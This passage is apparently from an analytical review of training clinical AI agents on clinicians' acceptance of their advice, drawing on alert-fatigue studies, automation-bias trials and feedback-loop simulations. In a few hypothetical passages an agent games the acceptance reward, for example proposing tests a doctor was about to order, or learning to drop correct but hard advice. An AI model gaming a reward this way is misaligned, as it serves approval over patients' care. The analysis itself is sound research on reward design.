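Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for what makes clinicians override alerts more often. They analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The reminders were for things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and a clinician accepted one by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

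Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues had an acceptance rate about 30% lower. The rate was also about 10% lower for every extra five percentage points in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning reminders shown again to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Neither the number of reminders nor the share of repeats has much to do with whether a particular reminder is right. An agent trained on these responses could score worse on a good recommendation just because four other messages appeared beside it.

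Ancker and colleagues also tested two popular explanations that their data didn't support. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of new reminders didn't steadily decline over time, although only six had enough data to test this. Acceptance of one of them, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then dropped, but patients seen late in the season may already have been vaccinated elsewhere.

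Clinicians' responses to repeated alerts were far from independent. They overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders if they had overridden the first one, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, they overrode 99.9% of repeats after overriding the first. Ten overrides of one alert for one patient may therefore reflect a single judgment, and a developer who counts them as ten will greatly overstate the evidence against the advice.

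Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, even after adjustment for differences between their patients, though both groups accepted very few (0.9% and 0.2%). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the alerts more because they have less training in pharmacology. Nobody reviewed whether the alerts were right, so the data can't show which group responded better.

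Clinicians may also respond to advice based on its timing, before they consider its content. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, a clinician describes opening a chart for a specific purpose and seeing an alert about the patient's resuscitation status. The clinician says that "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". Singh and colleagues would call that a workflow override.

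### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often clinicians accept bad advice, because the researchers write the bad advice themselves. Reviews of overrides can't measure this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output.

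In a study described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group received error-free recommendations, while for the other group the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

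Blinded reviewers gave the physicians an average score of 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice in three of the six cases, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, and the unaltered recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss in the three flawed cases was about twice the difference between the averages.

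It is harder to tell how much of this loss was automation bias, because the trial had no group without advice to show how the physicians would have done alone. The advice may have misled some physicians into a wrong diagnosis, while others may have been wrong anyway and only missed the help that the first group got. The advice did harm only where it caused the error, but an acceptance would be equally misleading as a reward in either case.

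A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether an on-screen warning helps. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

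So the meaning of an acceptance may depend on the interface as well as the clinician. But the trial doesn't establish that the traffic light made physicians think harder. The light added information about which advice was bad, so a physician could have improved her score by deferring to the light instead of to ChatGPT. Acceptances would then track correctness more closely because of the three rating models, not the physician's judgment.

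In a 2026 medRxiv preprint on neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves, researchers gave 225 physicians written cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately steered toward a harmful choice. The physicians reportedly made a harmful decision in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two detected the manipulation. The preprint has not gone through peer review, and these details are second-hand, from Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

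Those last two results are compatible. Physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, but they could reject a bad recommendation without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the system. A clinic therefore can't assume that staff who sometimes override a faulty agent will also report it.

If each harmful decision came from following the advice, P(accept | wrong) was about 0.49. This is the value of d + (1 − d)w, which isn't enough to determine d and w separately. Physicians may have deferred in 37% of decisions and accepted 20% of the bad advice when they checked it. Or they may all have checked, and half of them found the harmful option convincing. Asking clinicians to slow down would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

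### When the evidence contradicts the AI

Clinicians in practice see what happens to their patients, so they might learn to distrust a bad system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but both groups responded identically. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

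In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised patients' recovery rate from 20% to 70%, whatever their label. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

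In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was zero for both.

The physicians' own choices explain part of this. In the first experiment, they treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that, on average, they saw only about three untreated ones for comparison. But in the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered on their own. Most physicians still believed that the drug worked, even though the evidence against this was on the screen.

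These results don't translate directly into values of d or w, because the AI gave labels rather than recommendations and the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an outside system may be sensible when a doctor has no knowledge of the disease, but they argue that the physicians' judgments of effectiveness should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. The concern for developers is that seeing outcomes may not be enough to stop clinicians from accepting bad advice.

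Clinicians' own reports may not reliably show how much they rely on the AI. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' rating of this AI's reliability nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how they gave out the drug. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a similar result for 86 intensive-care doctors who chose doses of two drugs for a series of cases. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and simple explanations added no further influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations didn't correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

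### Clinicians who ignore or negotiate

Other studies describe clinicians who resist AI advice, sometimes when it is good. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they worked through real past sepsis cases with an AI tool that recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some clinicians negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. Even those who relied on the tool sometimes took only part of its advice.

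Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but didn't seem to change how often their decisions matched its recommendations. A developer who measured only confidence would have thought the explanations had worked.

Negotiation doesn't fit the model well because it has no single value for acceptance. A clinician who gives the recommended fluid but holds off on the blood-pressure drug may have accepted the correct half of the advice or the wrong half. A correct recommendation is also hard to define for sepsis, which Sivaraman and colleagues chose partly because experts disagree about its treatment and patients can die even after the best decisions. If reviewers can't agree on which recommendations are right, they can't measure q.

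Sivaraman and colleagues also cite experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice whatever its quality, while novices relied too much on wrong advice. In the model, s is close to w for such a sceptic. If she accepts 25% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.25, and her acceptance is weaker evidence that the advice was right than an acceptance in the middle row of the table, where clinicians defer half the time. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that a clinician is distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

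A clinician's orders may be more useful than her clicks for judging whether the agent's advice was right. Suppose she ignores the screen, works out the treatment herself and happens to order what the agent recommended. A system that labels by orders will record an acceptance, even though the recommendation had no effect on the patient's care. But because the agent didn't influence her decision, the match is unusually good evidence that the advice was right, or at least that it matched a competent clinician's judgment. The acceptances that show the agent was correct can therefore be quite different from those that show it was useful.

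Radiology offers some indirect evidence that experts give good advice too little weight. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed X-rays with the help of advice that was always correct, so any physician who gave a wrong diagnosis had failed to take good advice. Physicians who did not specialise in the task benefited considerably from AI advice that came with a marked-up image, and specialists benefited less. The specialists may have underweighted the advice, but they may also have needed it less because they more often knew the answer already.

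The Kenyan trial gives clearer evidence on this point, because officers there disregarded at least 150 red alerts whose advice the expert panel considered sound. An s of 0.9 could be much too high in a clinic like that, at least for advice that contradicts what the clinician has just written.

### From written cases to the ward

These experiments show that physicians can follow wrong advice often enough to make acceptance a poor guide to whether the advice was right. The rates may be higher or lower in a hospital.

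One reason to expect more deference on the ward is that clinicians there have less time. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Singh and colleagues estimate 80 to 120 recommendations a day, which would give a clinician four to six minutes for each in an eight-hour day, even if she did nothing else. The frequency of errors probably matters too. In both ChatGPT trials, half of the altered sets of advice contained errors, which might make an attentive physician suspicious by the fourth case. An agent that is right 95% of the time would give her far less reason to stay alert.

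Clinicians might be more careful with real patients. *Do as AI say*, a study of advice on chest X-rays, notes that a web-based experiment can only partly capture the risk of a decision. Such an experiment also lacks the conversations doctors have to share information about a patient. On a ward, clinicians can examine the patient, read the history and ask a colleague. They also usually know something about the disease, unlike the physicians who had to treat Lyndsay syndrome.

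The samples may be unusual too. *Do as AI say* over-represented less experienced physicians, and its discussion suggests they may be more prone to rely on advice. Vinas and colleagues depended on participants' own reports that they were doctors. In the neurocritical-care preprint, the researchers deliberately steered the advice toward harm, and an agent's ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

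Simulation can close some of this gap. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse. Physicians examined six simulated sepsis patients, reviewed their data and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs, with AI recommendations that were safe in some cases and unsafe in others. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time, so the study had a reasonable standard for calling a recommendation wrong. But the physicians wore eye trackers and knew they were being watched, and they had no other patients waiting.

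A hospital that wants to use acceptance as a reward therefore can't take d from a published experiment. It would have to estimate d for its own clinicians and for each type of recommendation, then measure it again later, because clinicians may check recommendations less as they get used to the agent.

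## Why the reward favours existing practice

The model in the last section assumed that clinicians who check a recommendation accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. That isn't guaranteed, because a clinician often has only her own plan to judge the advice against. If she accepts a recommendation only when it matches that plan, the agent is rewarded for predicting what she would have done anyway, even when her plan is bad.

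### The most common action wins

Write p(r | x) for the share of clinicians who would choose action r for a patient with record x if they saw no recommendation. If clinicians accept exactly what they would have done anyway, the chance that they accept r is also p(r | x), and the agent's acceptance rate becomes

J(π) = E[p(r | x)]

The expected reward is highest when the agent recommends the action clinicians most often take for each type of patient, whether that action helps or harms patients.

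Suppose clinicians treating one type of patient choose between a habitual treatment, H, and a better one, B. Unaided, 70% choose H and 30% choose B. Bad outcomes occur in 10% of the patients given H and 7% of those given B. Suppose also that the treatments cause the whole difference. These numbers are illustrative.

Clinicians accept 70% of recommendations if the agent always recommends H and 30% if it always recommends B. If the agent copied the clinicians' mix, recommending H for a random 70% of patients and B for the rest, they would accept only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Training therefore pushes the agent to recommend H for every patient of this type, although 30% of clinicians would choose B.

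Per 1,000 patients, current practice gives 91 bad outcomes (700 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.07). That number rises to 100 if everyone follows the agent, and would fall to 70 if everyone followed an agent that recommended B.

The rise from 91 to 100 happens only if clinicians who would have chosen B give H instead. Suppose that clinicians defer to the recommendation in a share d of decisions, and otherwise accept it only when it matches what they would have done anyway. The chance that they accept r is then d + (1 − d)p(r | x).

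| d | H accepted | B accepted | Difference (points) | Bad outcomes per 1,000 if the agent recommends H | Bad outcomes per 1,000 if the agent recommends B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 40 | 91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 65% | 20 | 95.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% | 4 | 99.1 | 72.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 | 70 |

The difference in acceptance is 0.4(1 − d), so the reward favours H whenever deference is less than total. At d = 0.9 the difference is only 0.04, but it would exceed two standard errors after about 240 responses to each recommendation, compared with about 11 when nobody defers. A large clinic group could collect that many quickly. At d = 1 clinicians accept every recommendation, so the agent keeps whichever treatment it started with or drifts between them by chance.

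The last two columns show that as deference rises, the difference in reward between H and B shrinks, but the agent's choice between them affects patients more.

In the terms of the last section, B is the correct recommendation here, so s is 0.3 and w is 0.7. A hospital's clinicians could accept correct advice more often than wrong advice overall, but accept wrong advice more often for some types of patient. The agent learns a separate answer for each type, so the overall average does not improve its recommendations for those patients.

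Clinicians sometimes change their minds when they see advice, so B can earn more reward than H, but only if it persuades many of the clinicians who would have chosen H. Suppose B persuades a share u of them, and H persuades nobody who would have chosen B. Clinicians who don't defer then accept B with probability 0.3 + 0.7u and H with probability 0.7, so B earns more only when u is above 57%.

The trials described earlier suggest this is a high bar. Ghazi's heart-failure alert changed the decision for only about 9% of the patients who would otherwise not have received an added drug. Officers in the Kenyan trial fully followed about a fifth of the red alerts and partly followed more than half. In a clinic like theirs, the result could depend on whether the labelling rule counts partial compliance as acceptance.

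### Advice that changes nothing

A recommendation that matches the clinician's plan earns the full reward but has no effect on the patient. This matters most when the agent can choose what to advise on.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the software has room for one suggestion per visit. It could suggest renewing a blood-pressure drug, which 98% of clinicians accept and 95% would have done anyway, or starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, which 25% accept and 5% would have done anyway. Over 1,000 visits, suggesting the renewal would get 980 acceptances and change 30 decisions, while suggesting the SGLT2 inhibitor would get 250 acceptances and change 200 decisions. An agent trained on acceptance would suggest the renewal.

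An agent can easily find advice that a clinician is likely to accept, because the patient's record contains the clinician's earlier actions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' decisions, such as the charges from a patient's first day. The models predicted deaths in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.89, close to published results for models that use the full record. Much of a model's predictive accuracy may therefore come from what clinicians already suspected about the patient.

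A companion post, *Behind the paper: machine learning for patient risk stratification*, gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A model may learn that a troponin test predicts a later diagnosis of heart attack. But doctors tend to order the test because they already suspect a heart attack, so the prediction is accurate but of little use to them. An agent could exploit the same pattern by waiting for the troponin order and then proposing a heart tracing that the doctor was about to order.

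### Suppression bias

Some clinicians agree with the agent's advice but override it because they aren't confident they can carry it out. The agent learns from these overrides to stop making recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

In the example from the last section, clinicians overrode the SGLT2 inhibitor recommendation 55% of the time. The rate ranged from 15% among experienced internists to 80% among early-career nurse practitioners. Suppose everyone who overrides it refers the patient to cardiology instead. The pooled responses then favour referral by 55 to 45. With β set to 1 for every clinician, the preference model described earlier would score the drug 0.2 points below referral (the natural logarithm of 45/55 is about −0.2). The internists' responses alone would put the drug 1.7 points above referral. An agent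 trained on the pooled data would therefore start recommending referral to everyone, including the internists who would have prescribed the drug.

This also makes the advice depend on who works at the clinic. If the only staff were internists and early-career nurse practitioners, a majority of responses would still favour the drug as long as internists gave at least 46% of them. If a clinic hired more junior staff, the agent could stop recommending the drug even though neither the patients nor the evidence had changed.

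Suppression bias resembles the H and B example, except that many of the clinicians who choose the common action know the other one is better. Singh and colleagues think it is most dangerous for complex treatments that guidelines recommend but many clinicians hesitate to start, where an agent could otherwise help most. At a minimum, they want developers to weight responses by a rough measure of skill, such as experience, and to monitor whether the agent's recommendations shift towards simpler actions over time.

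### Why withdrawn advice doesn't come back

Once the agent stops recommending the drug, clinicians can no longer accept or override the recommendation, so the estimate that led the agent to drop it does not change. The junior nurse practitioners might learn to start the drug within a year, or a new trial might convince everyone, but an agent that learns only from responses to its own advice would receive no evidence of either change.

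An agent can even drop advice that most clinicians would accept. Suppose it drops any recommendation that the first five clinicians all override. If 60% of clinicians would accept a recommendation, there is a 1% chance that the first five will all override it (0.4⁵). An agent with 300 such recommendations would drop about three of them.

Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiology:

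- The clinicians override referral recommendations, so the reward model gives referrals a lower value.
- The agent suggests fewer referrals, and doesn't flag the small group of patients who really need one.
- Those patients get worse, but the data shows only that some heart-failure patients deteriorated, with nothing to connect this to the missing referrals.

The usual measures would all look good. Override rates would be low because the agent had stopped giving the advice that clinicians rejected, and the reward model would fit its data well. To catch the problem, Singh and colleagues suggest sometimes showing low-ranked recommendations, comparing the agent's advice with guidelines, and tracking what the agent has stopped recommending. Alert filters need similar checks because they also hide advice.

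The orders may contain some of the missing information. Clinicians can still prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor without a prompt, and a system that learned from orders would detect an increase in these prescriptions that a system that learned only from clicks on its own recommendations would miss.

### Systems that learn from past orders

Several research groups have trained software to predict what clinicians order, using records from before the software gave any advice. These systems estimate p(r | x) directly, so they are examples of a policy that follows common practice.

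*OrderRex* (Chen, Podchiyska and Altman, 2015) used a year of hospital records covering more than 18,000 patients. Like an online shop's product recommendations, the system shows a doctor what other doctors ordered in similar cases.

Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, a later paper from Jonathan Chen's group at Stanford, trained a neural network on records from the university's hospital to predict which orders a patient would receive in the next 24 hours. They compared it with the hospital's order sets, which are templates that committees write for common situations. When each method caught about 47% of the orders that clinicians went on to place, 32% of the network's suggestions were right, meaning that a clinician ordered the item, compared with 15% of the items in the order sets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' orders are not a true gold standard, since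 physicians make mistakes, and say that expert review would be largely infeasible for a dataset of 57,624 patients.

Their data preparation also favoured common practice. They kept only orders that appeared at least 256 times, which reduced 14,914 possible orders to 1,639. The system could therefore never suggest a rare treatment or a new one, although the cutoff was a reasonable way to train a network and the remaining orders still made up more than 90% of all those placed. The system also learned from records made before 2011 and was tested on orders placed after 2011, so its training records were at least a year old when the test began.

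A language model can draw on guidelines and research as well as local records, but developers may still judge it by local habits. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes software that suggests changes to order sets. Physicians rated its suggestions for accuracy and usefulness, among other things. The researchers also checked the suggestions against past use. A proposed addition passed only if clinicians already ordered the item more often than about three-quarters of other items, so a useful test that most clinicians neglected would fail.

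According to Stanford's Scope blog, Chen's group tested whether learning from the best clinicians is safer than learning from everyone, which may reproduce the majority's habits. For each clinician, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 fell into a low-mortality group and 110 into a high-mortality group. The researchers then generated lists of suggested orders from the low-mortality clinicians' patients and from everyone's patients, and compared both with clinical guidelines.

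Lists learned only from the low-mortality clinicians were no better than lists learned from all clinicians. In the published results, which covered six common reasons for admission, the lists learned from all clinicians matched the guidelines with areas under the curve of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the low-mortality group's lists and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's own order sets. The lists learned from all clinicians also better predicted the orders for patients who had done better than expected (0.91 against 0.87). Chen attributes this to the larger group, in which unusual behaviour by individual doctors averages out.

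This is good evidence that common orders often agree with guidelines, but it doesn't rule out the H and B problem. The lists learned from everyone drew on five times as many patients (5,230 against 1,046), so some of their advantage may come from the amount of data. A clinician's patient mortality rate also reflects hundreds of decisions, so a doctor with an excellent overall record may still choose H for this type of patient. Because nobody treated patients according to the lists, the comparison can't show whether following them would have saved lives.

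The group later had physicians try a recommender on simulated patients. They used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where it offered any, but their orders were about as appropriate as those they entered without it. An acceptance reward would have given the recommender a near-perfect score.

### Unequal treatment as a habit

Existing practice includes treating some patients worse than others. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* reports an experiment in which clinicians assessed either a white male patient or a Black female patient. Their diagnoses were about equally accurate for both, but they initially recommended immediate referral to an emergency department, the treatment in the guidelines, 22% of the time for the man and 14% for the woman. Because so few clinicians chose referral for either patient, an agent trained on acceptance would probably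 recommend something else for both.

When clinicians are split almost evenly between two treatments, rewarding acceptance can turn a modest difference in care between groups into a complete one. Suppose clinicians give the right treatment to 55% of one group of patients and 45% of another. An agent that recommends the most common treatment in each group would recommend the right one to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

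This can happen only if the agent can tell the groups apart, but deleting race from the record may not prevent that. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) tested this with real hospital notes from which the researchers had removed explicit mentions of race. They paired the notes with invented treatment decisions that were biased against Black patients. Models trained on those decisions still made biased recommendations, because the way clinicians write about patients contains clues to race. Since the researchers created the bias, the experiment shows how a model could inherit it but doesn't measure how much real models do. They had real disparities in mind, including evidence that Black patients are about 30% less likely than white patients to be prescribed pain relief for acute pain in emergency settings.

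A different training label can remove some of the inherited bias. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of how severe radiologists judged their arthritis to be. This eliminated racial disparities in the X-ray assessments. The radiologists' grades had evidently left out something that mattered to patients, and a model trained to agree with radiologists would have left it out too.

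Singh and colleagues recognise that their method has this weakness. If a skilled clinician overrides a recommendation for a minority patient without a good reason, the system treats the override as high-quality evidence and may learn to make different recommendations for such patients. They say developers would need to add a fairness constraint before using the method at scale.

### The case for common practice

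An agent that follows the majority can do better than the average clinician, so Balagopalan and colleagues are a little too pessimistic when they object that a system trained to predict clinicians' decisions makes current clinical performance its ceiling. If the outcomes in the earlier example were swapped, so that 7% of patients had a bad outcome with H and 10% with B, current practice would give 79 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients and following the agent would give 70. In the original example, where the majority is wrong, following the agent causes nine more bad outcomes per 1,000 patients than current practice.

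An acceptance reward could do good overall if majorities are usually right. Suppose there are ten types of patient, with 1,000 patients in each, and the majority of clinicians is right about eight of them. If every clinician follows an agent that recommends the majority's choice, there are 9 fewer bad outcomes in each of those eight types and 9 more in each of the other two, a net reduction of 54. An agent that always recommended the better treatment would prevent 114, because moving the mistaken majority to that treatment prevents 21 bad outcomes in each of those two types.

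*Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers* offers some support for trusting prescribers' collective judgment. It used survey answers from 787 expert prescribers about how long to give antibiotics, and simulated groups that pooled their answers. Taking the median answer of three or more prescribers could bring prescriptions closer to guidelines. But pooling works by cancelling out individual errors, so it can't do much about an error that most prescribers share, such as a tendency to treat for too long.

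Software that learns from common practice may fall short of an ideal agent, but so may a physician working without it. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a lay summary of the 2015 study, asks whether past practice is the wisdom of the crowd or "the tyranny of the mob", and suggests that a fairer comparison is with a physician who has only her own experience. Faced with an unfamiliar case at night, she could well do better if she knew what thousands of colleagues had done.

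Imitation also limits how strange the advice can get. An agent that recommends only common treatments would not discover the trick of giving heparin just before each clotting test, because clinicians don't do that. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* contrasts systems that copy doctors, which ignore patients' outcomes, with systems trained on outcomes, which may recommend treatments obviously different from the doctors' own. One outcome-trained system, for sepsis, recommended less fluid and more of the drugs that raise blood pressure than clinicians gave. Such advice could save lives or could reflect a quirk in the data. In the H and B example, following the majority can raise bad outcomes from 91 to at most 100, but the harm from an untested treatment has no such limit. A common treatment can still be dangerous for a particular patient,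 such as someone with a rare allergy to the drug.

Finally, clinicians often know things that the record doesn't contain. The 70/30 split in the example might not reflect any disagreement. Some clinicians may have chosen B because their patients told them they had stopped taking a drug. If those patients were also healthier to begin with, B's lower rate of bad outcomes wouldn't show that B was better, and recommending it to everyone could do harm. Such cases lead to context overrides, though Singh and colleagues don't measure how often. Until the agent has the missing information, it will recommend H for every patient whose record looks the same, and patients who need B will depend on their clinicians to override it.

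## How deference and learning reinforce each other

The last two sections treated d, the share of decisions in which clinicians defer, as fixed. In a real clinic d could change, and the agent's acceptance rate could be one cause. When clinicians check less, they override less of the wrong advice, so the agent receives fewer corrections and its acceptance rate rises. If people take the higher rate to mean the agent has become more reliable, they will check even less. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe the training part of this loop, in which clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the algorithm learns the same mistakes again.

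### Ten rounds of rising acceptance

A small extension of the earlier model shows how far this could go. Keep q at 0.85, s at 0.9 and w at 0.2, and suppose that clinicians defer in 30% of decisions at the start. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The overall acceptance rate is

A = d + (1 − d)[qs + (1 − q)w]

The part in square brackets is the acceptance rate when clinicians check, which comes to 0.795. At the end of each round, which might be a month, clinicians see the overall rate, and d moves one fifth of the way towards it:

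new d = d + (A − d)/5

In the first round, A is about 0.86 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.795), so d rises from 0.30 to 0.41. After ten rounds, d reaches 0.88.

| Rounds completed | d | Overall acceptance | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden, per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 86% | 44% | 56% | 84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 59 |
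| 5 | 0.71 | 94% | 76% | 24% | 35 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 97% | 90% | 10% | 15 |

The agent is right 85% of the time in every row, but a manager who looked only at the third column would think it had improved steadily for ten months.

The effect on patients is smaller than it looks in the table, because clinicians who defer more also override less good advice. Per 1,000 recommendations, the number of wrong ones clinicians accept rises from 66 to 135, but the number of correct ones they override falls from 60 to 11. If both count equally as mistakes, the total rises from 126 to 146. More deference could even help patients in a clinic where checking mostly leads clinicians to reject good advice.

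The developers lose more, because acceptance becomes a weaker signal of whether advice is correct. At the start, the acceptance rate is 49 percentage points higher for correct advice than for wrong advice, but after ten rounds the difference is only 9 points. For the difference to exceed two standard errors, the developers would need about 5 responses to each kind of advice at the start and about 54 at the end. The reward still favours correct advice, because s is higher than w, so deference here slows the agent's learning without sending it in the wrong direction. Where clinicians' habits are wrong, as in the example of treatments H and B, the reward favoured wrong advice from the start.

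### When clinicians notice mistakes

The example depends on the strong assumption that clinicians treat the acceptance rate as a measure of how far to trust the agent. Under that rule, trust can only go up, because clinicians who check always accept some recommendations, which keeps the overall acceptance rate above d and pushes d towards 1. Even if only half of the recommendations were correct, d would reach 0.78 after ten rounds, but clinicians who kept finding errors would be unlikely to trust the agent that much.

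A more realistic rule lets the errors that clinicians catch reduce their trust. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and that a clinician catches is

C = (1 − q)(1 − d)(1 − w)

which is 8.4% at the start. Suppose that each percentage point of caught errors lowers d by k percentage points:

new d = d + (A − d)/5 − kC

When k is 1, the loop slows. In the first round, the acceptance rate raises d by 11.1 points and caught errors lower it by 8.4, so d rises by only 2.7 points. After ten rounds, d is 0.53, and clinicians accept 62% of wrong advice instead of 90%.

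When k is 2, the loop reverses. Deference falls by 5.7 points in the first round and reaches zero in the fifth. Acceptance then settles at about 80%, down from 86%, although the agent hasn't got worse. A developer who relied on the acceptance rate would be misled here too, because the rate would fall just as clinicians' responses became most informative.

The loop changes direction when k is about 1.3, but that threshold depends on the agent's accuracy. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, k would have to exceed 4.3, because there are so few errors to catch. For one that is right half the time, 0.28 would be enough. So clinicians should lose trust in a bad agent fairly quickly, but they are more likely to defer to a good one, and that deference hides its remaining mistakes. AHRQ similarly warns, in a brief on diagnostic safety, that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if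 AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few that occur.

Nobody has measured k in a clinic, and it probably varies with the kind of error. A dose that would have killed the patient is likely to affect trust more than ten unnecessary blood tests. Errors that show up only in patients' outcomes may have little effect on it. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians kept believing the AI's false labels even though they saw whether each patient recovered.

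### Intensive-care records with altered labels

The example so far kept the agent's accuracy constant. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated how a model's accuracy changes when its own mistakes enter its retraining data. The simulation used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 1996 to 2019. The models used 47 features, such as heart rate and blood-test results, to predict whether a patient would die, and about 10% did.

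The scenario is Challen and colleagues' palliative-care example, in which a wrong prediction of death brings about the death. No clinicians took part in the simulation, so Adam and colleagues reproduced their influence by changing the labels in the data:

1. They trained a model and chose a cut-off for predicting death. They usually set it so that the model would wrongly predict death for 20% of the patients who survived. This share is the false-positive rate.
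2. They gave the model a new batch of patients. Whenever it predicted death for someone who had survived, they changed that patient's label to "died" with probability γ, which stands for the clinician's trust in the model.
3. They retrained the model on data that included the altered batch, and reset the cut-off to bring the false-positive rate back to its target on the old and new data combined.
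4. They tested the model on separate patients whose labels they had not altered, then repeated the process with the next batch.

They left the labels unchanged when the model wrongly predicted survival, reasoning that a patient who would die regardless of treatment still dies if the model's mistake leads doctors to treat.

With full trust (γ = 1), the false-positive rate kept climbing as the updates accumulated, but the area under the curve (AUC) of a logistic regression model stayed about the same over 50 updates. The altered labels raised the risk scores, so more survivors crossed the cut-off, but they didn't much change the order of the scores, which is all that AUC measures. Resetting the cut-off didn't solve this, because many false alarms looked like correct predictions in the altered data.

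The damage did show up in the AUC of another model. Adam and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on the records in chronological order. A forest updated every year with the true labels had a clearly higher AUC than one trained on 1996–1997 and never updated. When the updates included altered labels, the updated forest did worse than the old one. Developers therefore have a difficult choice, because a model becomes outdated as medicine changes if they never update it, but can learn from its own errors if they do.

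The logistic regression's false-positive rate rose fastest when each update made a single adjustment using only the latest batch. Refitting on just the previous year's data was also one of the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had found it the best way to adapt to a new record system. Methods that kept all the data, including the original training set, did better because the many correct labels diluted the altered ones.

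### Clinicians' trust in the simulation

Adam and colleagues then varied the clinician's trust. Under constant trust, she followed the model in a fixed share of cases, between 50% and 90%, and used her own judgment in the rest. False positives rose considerably more slowly than under full trust. Varying her own false-positive rate between 1% and 20% made little difference, so even a fairly fallible clinician could slow the loop by sometimes ignoring the model.

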